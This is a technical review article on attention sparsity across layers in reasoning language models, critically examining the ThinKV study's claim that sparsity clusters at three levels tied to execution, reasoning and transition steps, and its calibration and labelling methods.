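# Attention sparsity across layers in reasoning models, and what it shows about how chains of thought are organised

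## Attention, layers and what sparsity measures

Attention sparsity describes how unevenly a language model spreads its attention over the text so far. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each new token it computes weights over the earlier ones. Attention is sparse when a handful of tokens take almost all the weight, and less sparse when hundreds share it. Engineers began measuring sparsity to save memory. More recently, researchers have used it to look for structure in the long written reasoning of newer models, most directly in a 2025 study that found sparsity clustering at three levels.

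### How a reasoning model produces a trace

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before its final answer. The trace is ordinary text, typically separated from the answer by special markers. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists exploration, backtracking and self-correction among the contents of a trace. *ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025), the three-level study, reports average trace lengths of 9,020 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 14,166 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

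Generation has two phases. In the prefill phase the model processes the whole prompt at once. It then writes its output token by token, and the generation of one token is a decode step. At each decode step the current token passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and each layer contains a set of attention heads (again 32 in that model) that run in parallel. A head brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. It first computes a row of weights:

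weights = softmax(qKᵀ / √d)

Here q, the query, is a list of d numbers that the head computes from the current token. K is a table with one row, a key, for every token in the context, and each key is also d numbers long. Multiplying q by Kᵀ gives one score per token, which is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each token's weight by another vector, that token's value, and adds up the results to get its output.

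Softmax exponentiates the scores, so modest gaps in score become large gaps in weight. A token whose scaled score is 4.6 below the highest gets about one hundredth of the highest weight, because e to the power 4.6 is about 100. But softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so sparse attention in an ordinary model means that many weights are nearly zero, and researchers have to choose what counts as nearly zero.

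At each decode step, each attention head produces one row of weights, with one weight for each token so far. The Llama model produces 1,024 rows per step, or about nine million over a 9,000-token trace. That is too many to inspect individually, and the obvious way to condense them is to summarise each row with a single number.

### Why engineers started counting small weights

An earlier token's keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them, so the model stores them and reads them back at each decode step. This store is the KV cache. It grows with every token, and so does the work of reading it. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) puts its size at 2NDL numbers, for N tokens, L layers and vectors of D numbers. With 100,000 tokens, 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and two bytes per number, the cache takes 52 gigabytes. (Many current models let heads share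 keys and values, which makes the cache smaller but leaves it growing in proportion to N.)

Long inputs used to be the main problem, but with reasoning models it is long outputs. Ramachandran and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B needs 50 gigabytes of cache to generate 32 outputs of about 32,000 tokens each in parallel, plus 40 gigabytes for its parameters. The total of 90 gigabytes exceeds the 80 available on an Nvidia A100 processor.

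If most of the weights are close to zero, much of that cache may contribute very little to the output. In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested this on OPT, an older open model with no reasoning training, by running it on Wikipedia text and counting the weights below 1% of the largest weight in their row. In almost every layer, more than 95% of the weights were below this threshold. They inferred that 5% of the cache could be enough at each step, which would allow up to a twentyfold saving. *ThinKV* adopted the same goal and the 1% threshold.

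### Three measures of concentration

Under the 1% rule used here, attention sparsity is the fraction of tokens in a row whose weight is below 1% of the row's largest weight. Equivalently, it is the fraction whose score is more than 4.6 below the top score. Higher sparsity means more concentrated attention.

Another measure is the smallest fraction of tokens in a row that together hold 80% of the attention weight. This 80% share is low when attention is concentrated. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, and found that in most layers about a fifth of the reasoning tokens held 80% of the weight that fell on reasoning tokens. The layer-by-layer analysis uses only one worked example, averaged over 32 heads, so the figure is more an illustration than an estimate.

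Entropy needs no cut-off at all. For weights a₁, a₂ and so on it is

H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

Attention entropy equals zero when one token receives all the weight, and reaches its maximum, ln N, when N tokens share the weight equally. That maximum rises with the length of the text, from 6.9 at 1,000 tokens to 9.2 at 10,000, so raw entropy tends to rise along a trace even if nothing else changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, therefore divide it by ln N. They also distinguish it from the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures uncertainty about the next token. Across 97,995 tokens, the two correlated only weakly, at −0.19.

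Suppose a row has eight attention weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.012, 0.005 and 0.003. The cut-off is 1% of the largest weight, or 0.006. Two of the eight weights fall below it, so sparsity is 25%. The two largest weights add up to 0.80, so the 80% share is also two out of eight, or 25%. The two figures match by coincidence, since sparsity generally rises as attention becomes more concentrated, while the 80% share falls. The entropy is 1.21, which is 0.58 of the maximum, ln 8 = 2.08. An even spread over about 3.4 tokens would have the same entropy.

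A row can have very high sparsity even when most of its attention is spread thinly over many tokens. In a longer row, suppose one token has a weight of 0.30 and 700 others have 0.001 each. The cut-off is 0.003, so all 700 fall below it and sparsity is 99.9%. But those 700 tokens together hold 70% of the weight. Reaching 80% takes 501 of the 701 tokens, and the entropy is 0.79 of its maximum.

Yang and Li (2026) prove in *Beyond Sparse Weights* that, in general, a small count of large weights does not imply that a few tokens hold most of the weight. If the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the number of weights above a suitably chosen cut-off grows only logarithmically with context length, but it takes about 61% of the tokens to hold 90% of the weight. A count showing 95% sparsity is therefore not enough evidence that a 5% cache would suffice. Even when a group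 of tokens has a small total weight, its contribution also depends on the tokens' values, which the head multiplies by the weights and which may reinforce or cancel one another.

Measures of sparsity can disagree in principle, but in trained models they often agree. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on texts of different lengths and finds that longer training texts raise threshold sparsity and lower entropy. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, entropy correlated at 0.85 across task categories with the share of tokens a model needed to keep 95% of its performance. Despite this agreement, a result that appears under only one measure still deserves suspicion.

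All three figures measure how concentrated attention is but not where it falls, whether on the previous word, the original question or a result from 5,000 tokens back. Shuffling the eight weights among the eight tokens therefore changes none of them. Li and colleagues found that the tokens they classed as concentrated could even attend slightly further back than the diffuse ones.

### From 32 heads to one figure per layer

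One can calculate a layer's sparsity by measuring each head's row and averaging the results, or by averaging the rows and measuring once, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose a layer has two heads. One produces the eight weights above, and the other produces the same weights in reverse order, so it concentrates on the opposite end of the text. Each head has a sparsity of 25%, so the first method gives 25%. The average row is 0.3015, 0.1025, 0.056, 0.04 and then the same four numbers in reverse. None of these is below the cut-off, so the second method gives a sparsity of zero.

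| Row | Sparsity (below 1% of the largest) | 80% share | Entropy | Entropy ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weights, one head | 25% | 25% | 1.21 | 0.58 |
| Average of that head and its mirror image | 0% | 50% | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| One weight of 0.30 and 700 of 0.001 | 99.9% | 71% | 5.20 | 0.79 |

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tabular data, points out that averaging attention matrices before computing entropy can only bias the result upward, by Jensen's inequality. The paper discusses averaging over samples, but the inequality also holds for averaging over heads.

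How much it matters whether entropy is computed before or after averaging a layer's heads depends on whether those heads attend to the same things, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports an image model whose individual heads have low entropy while their average has high entropy, because each head covers a different region. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how language models count letters, computes entropy before averaging. It uses selected heads for its main measurements, on the grounds that an average over all of them would mix unrelated functions. By contrast, *ProxyAttn* (2025) finds that heads in the same layer of a language model mostly favour the same tokens in long texts and differ mainly in how sparse they are. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) tried both orders in a system for locating objects in images and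 got similar results.

Ramachandran and colleagues average attention scores across heads before measuring sparsity. For heads that share keys, the researchers first take the largest score within each sharing group, apply softmax again, and then average over the groups. A fall in a layer's sparsity could therefore mean either that individual heads spread their attention more widely or that they stayed just as concentrated but their attention overlapped less, and the layer's sparsity value alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

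### Peaks in a distribution

Suppose someone records one layer's sparsity at every decode step of a 9,000-token trace and draws a histogram of the 9,000 values. The histogram has one peak, or mode, if the values scatter around a single typical level. If they gather around several levels and rarely fall between them, it has several peaks, and the distribution is multi-modal.

Real histograms are ragged, so they need smoothing before their modes can be found. *ThinKV* uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded value with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps, and then looks for the local maxima of the resulting curve. The number of peaks depends on the width chosen for the bumps, because bumps that are too narrow turn noise into peaks and bumps that are too wide merge separate peaks.

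A histogram also discards the order of the tokens. Two peaks could mean that a layer attends broadly for 200 tokens while the model calculates, then narrowly for the next 200 while it reconsiders. They could equally mean that attention is narrow on every punctuation mark and broad on every number, switching several times a sentence with no longer phases. Distinguishing these cases requires checking where in the trace each sparsity level occurs.

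### Other things called sparsity

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) defines activation sparsity as the proportion of a layer's hidden units whose value is close to zero for a given input. This proportion has no direct connection with which earlier tokens an attention head reads. The paper reports more activation sparsity in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, when the prompt included worked step-by-step solutions than when it held only the problem.

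"Sparse" can also describe features instead of units. Cheng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. These auxiliary networks re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ran the model with its chain of thought and with the thinking section forced to be empty, and called the thinking mode sparse. Among the 20 most active features in each mode, the average activation was lower with thinking (about 9.0 against 11.7) and the peak was higher (about 75 against 60). Their autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active per token, 20 by the end of training, so "sparse" here describes how unevenly activation is spread across the most active features. We can't tell from either result whether attention was narrow or broad, because a head can attend to a single token and pass on a value that activates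 thousands of units.

In sparse-attention methods, by contrast, an engineer sets the sparsity. The system in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* retrieves only the k keys with the highest scores at each step. It kept over 95% of the model's performance on common benchmarks while attending to less than 2% of the input tokens. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) similarly selects blocks of tokens during long reasoning. In a test that used the model's full attention to pick the best blocks, Qwen3-14B lost no accuracy on any task with a budget of 2,000 tokens. These experiments give good reason to think that a model can work from a small part of its context. But the number of tokens read is a setting, and if it stays fixed throughout a trace, it cannot show how the model's own attention would have widened and narrowed.

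The question here is whether changes in attention sparsity along a trace mark changes in what the model is doing, such as moving from planning to calculation or from calculation to expressing doubt.

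## The study that found three levels of sparsity

Ramachandran and colleagues looked for such changes for use in ThinKV, their compression system. ThinKV saves memory by storing some stretches of a trace at lower precision and deleting tokens from others, so it needs a label for each stretch while the model is still writing. Earlier methods searched the text for keywords, which fails when a model expresses the same doubt in different words. Sparsity looked more reliable because it comes from the model's computation and does not depend on wording.

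### The observation

The main evidence is two plots of sparsity against decode step. One shows layer 10 of R1-Llama-8B on AIME, and the other shows layer 4 of R1-Llama-70B on LiveCodeBench. These are Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on traces from its much larger reasoning model, R1. In both layers, Ramachandran and colleagues saw sparsity cluster at three levels, a distribution they call tri-modal.

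The team interpreted the highest level of sparsity as transition (doubt and backtracking), the middle level as reasoning (systematic thinking) and the lowest as execution (calculation or writing code). These names are an interpretation of the measurements, based on keywords that the team matched to the levels. On this reading, a model spreads its attention most widely when it calculates and narrows it when it expresses doubt or backtracks. This order is unexpected, because a calculation might seem to need only the few numbers involved.

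The appendix adds nine single-layer plots from R1-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and R1-Qwen-14B, another model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. Including the two main plots, there are eleven, a small sample given that R1-Llama-8B alone has 32 layers. The text does not give the positions of the peaks, the depths of the dips between them or the number of decode steps at each level.

The appendix also has attention maps for each of the three labels, which show the same ordering. Each decode step has only one query, so each map is a single row of weights repeated to fill the image. The maps cover only a few selected steps, so they can't be used to judge how common each level is.

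The missing positions matter because sparsity is measured as a fraction of a very long row. With 10,000 tokens in the context, sparsity levels of 97%, 98% and 99% mean that 300, 200 and 100 tokens lie above the cut-off. Levels that look close on a plot can therefore differ threefold in the number of tokens with substantial weight.

### Calibration: from readings to thresholds

To use the levels as labels, ThinKV needs two thresholds, one between the low and middle levels and one between the middle and high levels. Ramachandran and colleagues find them before deployment with a calibration procedure:

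1. Run the model on 100 prompts, drawn at random from a set of reasoning problems called s1K, and record the sparsity of every layer at every decode step.
2. For each prompt and each layer, smooth the readings into a curve with kernel density estimation.
3. Count the peaks of each curve.
4. For each prompt, keep only the layers whose curve has exactly three peaks.
5. Keep only the layers that passed step 4 on all 100 prompts.
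6. For each remaining layer and each prompt, find the two low points between the three peaks. Average the lower ones to get the first threshold and the higher ones to get the second.

For R1-Llama-8B, a 9,000-token trace produces 288,000 readings in the first step, 9,000 for each layer. The smoothed curve for one layer and one prompt is

f(x) = (1 / Mh) Σₘ K((x − xₘ) / h)

where x₁ to x_M are the layer's M readings, K is the shape of the smoothing bump and h is its width. A peak is any point where the slope of f is zero and its second derivative is negative.

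The paper specifies neither K nor h, and the number of peaks can depend on both. Suppose K is a normal curve and a layer has many readings, split equally between two normal clusters centred on 0.85 and 0.91, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. Smoothing widens each cluster's standard deviation to √(0.02² + h²). The sum of two equal normal curves has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. These centres are 0.06 apart, so the smoothed curve has two peaks if h is below about 0.022 and one if it is above.

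The printed algorithm also sets no minimum height for a peak, so even tiny ripples count. A layer with three tall peaks fails if it has a ripple in one tail, because that makes four peaks, while one tall peak and two ripples are enough to pass. The team may have filtered out ripples, but the algorithm doesn't include a step for it.

Step 5 is very strict, since a layer must show exactly three peaks on all 100 prompts to pass. A layer that did so on 95% of prompts, independently each time, would have a 0.6% chance of passing, and at 99% the chance would be 37%. This supports the finding, because if the peaks were random noise in the curves, almost no layer would produce exactly three of them on 100 traces in a row.

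The team may not have applied the rule as printed. The algorithm takes the desired number of layers as an input but never uses it. Ramachandran and colleagues settled on four layers because four gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency for R1-Llama-8B, but they also tried all 32. The printed rule is unlikely to have selected all 32, because they report that some layers lack three clear levels. So some other step must have set the number, perhaps a ranking of layers or a looser version of step 5. This matters because a layer with three peaks on all 100 prompts is much stronger evidence of three levels than a layer with three peaks on 60.

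With four layers and 100 prompts, each final threshold is the mean of 400 low points:

θⱼ = (1 / 400) Σ_ℓ Σ_p θⱼ(ℓ, p)

Here j is 1 or 2, ℓ runs over the four layers and p over the prompts. Averaging gives one pair of thresholds for the whole model, even if one layer's levels lie well above another's.

### Labelling tokens during generation

As the model generates text, ThinKV averages the current sparsity of the four chosen layers and compares it with the two thresholds. It labels the text execution if the average is below the lower threshold, reasoning if it is between the two, and transition if it is above the higher one. It updates the label every 128 tokens, so an AIME trace of average length gets about 70 labels. ThinKV treats all prompt tokens as reasoning, so it doesn't measure their sparsity.

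Ramachandran and colleagues chose an interval of 128 tokens between updates because segments typically run for 100 to 300 tokens, both in their own plots and in earlier work. At that interval, many tokens would get the wrong label even if every reading were perfect. If changes of activity fall at random between updates, the old label persists for an average of 64 tokens after each change. With 200-token segments, nearly a third of the text would carry the previous segment's label. A 100-token segment would have a 22% chance of falling entirely between two updates and never getting its own label.

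Each label also appears to be based on a measurement from a single decode step. In the appendix pseudocode, the command that measures sparsity runs only on every 128th step, and no command stores readings from the steps in between. The paper's timing figures are consistent with this, since the update runs on 0.7% of decode steps and one step in 128 is 0.78%. The main text describes averaging over layers but doesn't mention averaging over steps.

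If so, the label for 128 tokens depends on the one token the model is writing at the time of the update. If 80% of the steps in a segment have the sparsity typical of that segment, a single reading would give the wrong label 20% of the time. A majority vote over 15 readings would be wrong about 0.4% of the time if the errors were independent. The team does allow for mistakes. One of their reasons against updating less often is that longer intervals leave fewer opportunities to correct mispredictions.

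The pseudocode also differs from the main text in how it assigns labels. It measures sparsity in every layer of the model and labels each layer separately, whereas the paper's formal definition gives each token one category that all layers share. Taken literally, the pseudocode could label the same 128 tokens as execution in one layer and transition in the next, and it would also label the layers that failed calibration.

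This can matter a lot. Suppose layer A has sparsity peaks at 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94, with low points at 0.79 and 0.89. Layer B has peaks at 0.88, 0.93 and 0.98, with low points at 0.91 and 0.95. Averaging the two layers' low points gives thresholds of 0.85 and 0.92.

| State of the two layers | A | B | Average | Label from the average | Label from A alone | Label from B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
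| Both at their low level | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | Execution | Execution | Reasoning |
| Both at their middle level | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.885 | Reasoning | Execution | Transition |
| Both at their high level | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | Transition | Transition | Transition |
| A low, B high | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 | Reasoning | Execution | Transition |

When the two layers change level together, the average always gives the right label, while the layer-by-layer rule gets three of six wrong. But if the layers disagree, as in the last row, the average gives a label that matches neither. Averaging therefore makes sense only if the chosen layers change level together, and Ramachandran and colleagues do not report whether they do.

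Compression can also change the measured sparsity. The published calibration runs the model with its full cache, but in use ThinKV deletes tokens. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 tokens lie below the cut-off, for a sparsity of 97%. If the system deletes 9,000 of those, 700 of the remaining 1,000 lie below it and sparsity falls to 70%, although attention to the surviving tokens has hardly changed. *G-KV* (2025), which introduces another compression method for reasoning models, reports such a drop. Sparsity was significantly lower with the cache limited to 512 tokens than with the full cache, though still considerable.

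*Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) compares its own method with a rebuilt version of ThinKV. It reports that thresholds computed offline do not transfer to generation with a compressed cache, so the rebuilt version uses tertiles, the two values that divide the readings into three equal groups. Every distribution has tertiles, even one with a single peak, so this version sorts tokens into three classes whether or not three levels exist. The comparison therefore tests the compressor but not the original observation of three sparsity levels.

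However, the labels in the original system do not seem to have collapsed into one class. ThinKV stores reasoning and execution tokens at 4 bits per number and transition tokens at 2 bits. Ramachandran and colleagues report an average of 3.4 bits, which implies that roughly 30% of the stored tokens were labelled as transitions. Either their thresholds worked better than those in the rebuilt version, or their implementation included an adjustment that the paper does not describe.

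### Layers and models without three clear levels

Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that some layers have more than three levels or unclear boundaries between levels, but they do not count these layers. They give GPT-OSS-20B as an example. The appendix plots several of its layers on AIME under the heading "Hard to distinguish cases", next to plots of clearer layers from this and other models.

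The paper's annotated example trace and its estimates of how much each type of segment matters also come from GPT-OSS-20B. Those results depend on the accuracy of the labels, which in turn depends on finding enough clear layers in a model where some are ambiguous. The ambiguous layers don't in themselves undermine the method, since ThinKV needs only a few clear ones. But they do mean that sparsity is tri-modal in some layers, not across the models as a whole.

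The paper also states that language models without reasoning training show no distinct thought types, but it presents no sparsity distribution to support this. It makes the claim when introducing a compression test in which a Llama model and a Phi model wrote emails, blog posts, essays and fiction in response to 60 prompts. Because the team expected no distinct types, they set the number of types to one, so ThinKV treated every token alike. The resulting texts scored about as well as those written with the full cache. This shows that the compressor can work without labels, but it doesn't show whether sparsity in these models had one peak or three.

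Even with a histogram, the comparison couldn't show whether the models or the task caused any difference, because both changed. Essays contain few calculations and little backtracking, so a reasoning model might show fewer levels on them too. A cleaner test would feed the same finished trace to R1-Llama-8B and the ordinary Llama model from which DeepSeek made it, then compare the distributions layer by layer. If the ordinary model had the same three peaks, they would reflect the text or the architecture rather than reasoning training.

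Another candidate is Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a thinking trace. Ramachandran and colleagues compared its accuracy in the two modes but did not report its sparsity in either.

### Selecting layers by their number of peaks

The calibration selects layers because they have three peaks, so the selected layers are not evidence that layers usually have three. If the number of types were set to two, the same algorithm would look for layers with two peaks.

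The team varied the number of types on R1-Llama-8B. For each number, they selected layers with that many peaks, and they note that sometimes fewer than four such layers were available. This suggests that the model used for the main example also has layers with other numbers of peaks.

ThinKV uses three types because that setting gave the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench. That is a good reason to give a compressor three labels, but weak evidence about how many states the model has. With fewer than three types, there is no transition label to trigger the trimming of older segments, so ThinKV deletes tokens only when the cache exceeds its budget. Three types could therefore have scored best because that trimming schedule works well.

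The way layers were selected does not fully explain the three-level pattern. If the team applied step 5 as printed, each chosen layer had exactly three peaks on 100 different problems, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The plotted traces also come from AIME and LiveCodeBench, while the calibration used s1K, though this check is weaker because the paper does not state whether the calibration selected layers 10 and 4. The study therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that some layers of some reasoning models have three levels of sparsity. Testing whether three is the natural number of levels for a whole model would require data from the discarded layers.

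Peak counts for every layer would greatly affect how to interpret the three levels. If 4 of the 32 layers in R1-Llama-8B had three peaks and the other 28 had one, the three levels would be a peculiarity of a few layers, though perhaps an informative one. If ten layers had two peaks and six had four, the number of peaks would look like a property of each layer, with no special link to three kinds of reasoning. If nearly all the layers had three peaks and changed level at the same tokens, that would be good evidence of a state shared across the model.

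The counts would be more convincing if they covered a range of bump widths, h, because a real peak should remain when h changes moderately. Silverman's test is a more formal check. It finds the smallest h at which the curve has no more than a given number of peaks, then uses simulation to check whether a distribution with that many peaks would plausibly need so much smoothing. Readings at neighbouring tokens are probably related, so the simulation would have to resample whole runs of tokens to preserve that relationship.

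Peak counts also don't show where in the trace each level occurs. ThinKV's 128-token labels rely on a level lasting for many tokens at a time, and the paper's main evidence for this is its plots of sparsity along the trace. One direct test would be to measure how often two readings 20 tokens apart fall at the same level.

### Other measurements of the same models

No later study appears to have repeated the measurement and published the distributions. Two other groups have measured sparsity in R1-Llama-8B, but neither looked for separate levels.

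The closer of the two is Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Lethe*, a paper on another system for shrinking the cache. They tracked sparsity by layer and decode step in R1-Llama-8B and in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, also from DeepSeek. Their measure is Hoyer sparsity, which has no cut-off. For a row of n attention weights it is

(√n − 1 / √(Σ aᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

This measure equals 0 when all the weights are equal and 1 when one token has all the weight. The row of eight weights from the previous section scores 0.70, against 25% under the threshold rule. The row with one weight of 0.30 and 700 of 0.001 scores 0.91, against 99.9%. The two measures can therefore give quite different values for the same level, and a gap between levels that is visible in one might be narrow in the other.

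Zeng and colleagues show heatmaps for three prompts, with traces of 5,700, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens. Sparsity varied along the traces as well as between layers. In the R1-Llama-8B trace, layer 13's sparsity fluctuated. In one of the Qwen traces, the early layers started with low sparsity and became more selective as the text grew. This agrees with Ramachandran and colleagues' finding that a layer's sparsity changes during generation. But Zeng's group describes fluctuation and drift and does not mention three levels, and they found that the pattern depended on the prompt. That is hard to reconcile with a calibration that requires the same layers to have exactly three peaks on every prompt. Both results could still be true, because clusters are hard to see in a heatmap's continuous colours and Zeng's group did not count peaks.

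*G-KV* measured sparsity in the same Llama and Qwen models with the full cache, using queries from only the last 16 tokens, and found it extremely high in most layers. Sixteen tokens are far too few to reveal phases that last 100 tokens or more, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the three levels. It suggests that in most layers any separate levels would fall within a narrow range near 100%, where the peak count would be especially sensitive to the unreported h.

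## Do the sparsity levels match kinds of reasoning step?

Even if the three levels are real, they support ThinKV's labels only if sparsity tends to be high where a model expresses doubt and low where it calculates. Checking this requires a second set of labels for the same text, made by someone who has not seen the attention data. Several groups have labelled reasoning traces this way, though with different categories.

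### How other studies label steps

In *SEAL*, a paper on shortening traces, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each trace at its blank lines and sorted the paragraphs into three types. A paragraph counts as transition, where the model switches to another approach, if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another method". It counts as reflection, where the model checks its work, if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify" or "make sure". Everything else counts as execution, where the model works through the problem. Researchers still use these rules, for example in *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a study of reasoning models with parts pruned to save computation.

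Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label reasoning steps with six categories: initialization, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. Ramachandran and colleagues credit this work with eight categories and a keyword list for each, but the paper describes six, and its labelling did not rely on keywords.

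Models without reasoning training also write different kinds of step, although *ThinKV* claims that they have no distinct thought types. Venhoff's group used the six categories to label answers from five reasoning models and five ordinary ones. The reasoning models backtracked and expressed uncertainty more, but both kinds of model devoted similar shares of their sentences to initialization and deduction. These labels describe the text, so they don't show whether the ordinary models' attention also differs between kinds of step.

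*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scheme, which sorts sentences into eight categories by function. GPT-4o applied it to 20 traces from R1-Qwen-14B, one of the models in ThinKV's appendix. The traces were one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten hard mathematics problems.

| Sentence function | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Active computation | 32.7% |
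| Fact retrieval | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management, including backtracking | 14.0% |
| Problem setup | 2.4% |
| Final answer | 0.7% |
| Result consolidation and self-checking together | about 14.6% |

The last row is what remains after the other six, and may include a few sentences that GPT-4o could not classify. The instructions also let GPT-4o assign several functions to even a single sentence.

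### Where ThinKV's names came from

Ramachandran and colleagues used a short list of keywords to name their levels. Words such as "Suppose", "Find", "Think" and "Verify" indicate reasoning. "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and phrases like "Earlier I said that" indicate transition. "Now", "The steps are" and any equation or code indicate execution.

The team describes the keywords as illustrative and does not use them at runtime. The list follows SEAL's approach but divides the categories differently. The table below applies both sets of rules to example sentences from *Thought Anchors*, treating each sentence as a separate paragraph.

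| Sentence | ThinKV's keywords | SEAL's rules | Function in *Thought Anchors* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need to find the area of a circle…" | Reasoning | Execution | Problem setup |
| "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π" | Execution | Execution | Active computation |
| "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" | Transition | Reflection | Uncertainty management |
| "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π" | Reasoning or execution | Reflection | Self-checking |

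The last sentence contains both "verify" and an equation, and ThinKV's list has no rule for choosing between them. Merging SEAL's reflection and transition types does not reconcile the schemes either, because that would group checking with doubt, while ThinKV groups it with systematic thinking. Finding three types of thought in one paper therefore does not replicate the three types in the other.

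Ramachandran's group presents the levels without reporting how often each keyword occurred at each level, or an agreement score against labels from people or another model. Without such a score, readers can't tell how often the names are right.

Some indirect evidence comes from R1-Llama-8B, where the labels included more transitions on AIME than on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. This would be expected if harder problems cause more doubt. But the AIME traces were also more than three times as long (9,020 tokens against 2,468), so anything that increases sparsity as the text grows would produce the same result.

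Frequencies can also be roughly compared for R1-Qwen-14B. ThinKV stored this model's tokens at an average of 3.5 bits, which implies that about a quarter of them carried the transition label. In *Thought Anchors*, 14% of the same model's sentences were classed as uncertainty management. Mislabelling could explain the gap, and so could harder problems, since ThinKV's figure comes from AIME and programming tasks.

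A better check would compare how common high-sparsity segments are in correct and incorrect traces matched for length. Chen and colleagues found that, on problems of similar difficulty, incorrect answers contained more reflection and transition than correct ones. If high sparsity marks doubt, high-sparsity segments should also be more common in incorrect traces.

### How far keywords can be trusted

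Keywords miss some of the doubt in a trace. When the SEAL researchers made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely, the models produced more reflection and transition steps in other wording. This supports the decision in *ThinKV* to look for a signal that doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it also makes a keyword list a weak way to find out what such a signal represents.

Keywords may also mark doubt that the model might not express if it continued from the same point again. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) took 541 points where keyword rules had found reflection or transition in traces from a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters). They cut the text just before each point and had the model write ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens. On average, only 16.7% of the continuations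 showed the behaviour again, and at 93.3% of the points it did not recur reliably.

The experiment shows that the model's state just before a keyword such as "Wait" usually didn't determine that doubt would follow. It doesn't quite show that keyword matching is a poor proxy for genuine behaviour, as Zhuang and colleagues conclude, because a model can have a one-in-six chance of writing "Wait", write it, and then really go back over its work. Their second result is stronger evidence of noisy labels. They used only the reliable points to build a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations to reduce reflection. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.4% with this vector, compared with 73.4% for SEAL's vector and 60.8% with no steering. Most of the gain came from filtering the points, and some came from a separate step that removed question-specific content.

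If doubt arises in a model only when it samples the word "Wait", a measurement taken ten tokens earlier would detect little of it. High sparsity that reflects doubt would then have to begin at that word or later.

### An annotated trace

*ThinKV* includes in its appendix a trace of GPT-OSS-20B solving an AIME problem, with ThinKV's labels added. The problem takes every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin, and asks for the largest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The model reaches the correct answer, 480, but first spends a long time on whether the diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular, which they always are. The first three labelled segments come from this detour.

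The segment labelled reasoning contains a long back-and-forth over whether even a square has perpendicular diagonals, with "Wait" appearing twice and nearly the same question repeated many times. A calculation then confirms that the square's diagonals are perpendicular, using coordinates for the corners to find slopes of 1 and −1. Under the keyword list, this segment could be given any of the three labels.

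The transition segment opens with "Wait property" and uses "Wait" three times. It also derives the lengths of the diagonals of a rhombus with side a and angle θ as 2a cos(θ/2) and 2a sin(θ/2).

The execution segment starts mid-sentence, with a question about when the diagonals are perpendicular, followed by "Wait maybe property". The rest is mostly calculation. For a rhombus with a 60° angle, the model finds that the diagonals have slopes of √3/3 and −√3. These multiply to −1, so the diagonals are perpendicular, but the model writes −3 and wrongly concludes that only a square has this property.

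The labels have some basis in the text. The transition segment begins with the expected keyword, and the execution segment has the most sustained algebra. But a reader with only the text would probably label the first segment as doubt. Ramachandran's group also chose this trace as their illustration, so it may fit the labels better than a typical trace.

One trace isn't enough to estimate an error rate or to tell why a label looks wrong. The measurement may have been poor, since GPT-OSS-20B is the model with the ambiguous layers. Or the sparsity level may reflect a real change in the model's processing that the wording doesn't express, but then the keywords wouldn't be evidence for calling that change "reasoning" or "transition".

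The mid-sentence break suggests a more mechanical cause, since a system that updates its labels every 128 tokens will often split sentences. If each label depends on a single reading, as the pseudocode indicates, a segment that opens with "Wait" may get its label from that word alone. One could test this by moving the update points by 20 tokens and counting how many labels change.

### How many steps fit in 128 tokens

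The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* average 4,208 tokens and 144.2 sentences, or about 29 tokens per sentence. A 128-token window therefore spans about 4.4 sentences, which all get the same label.

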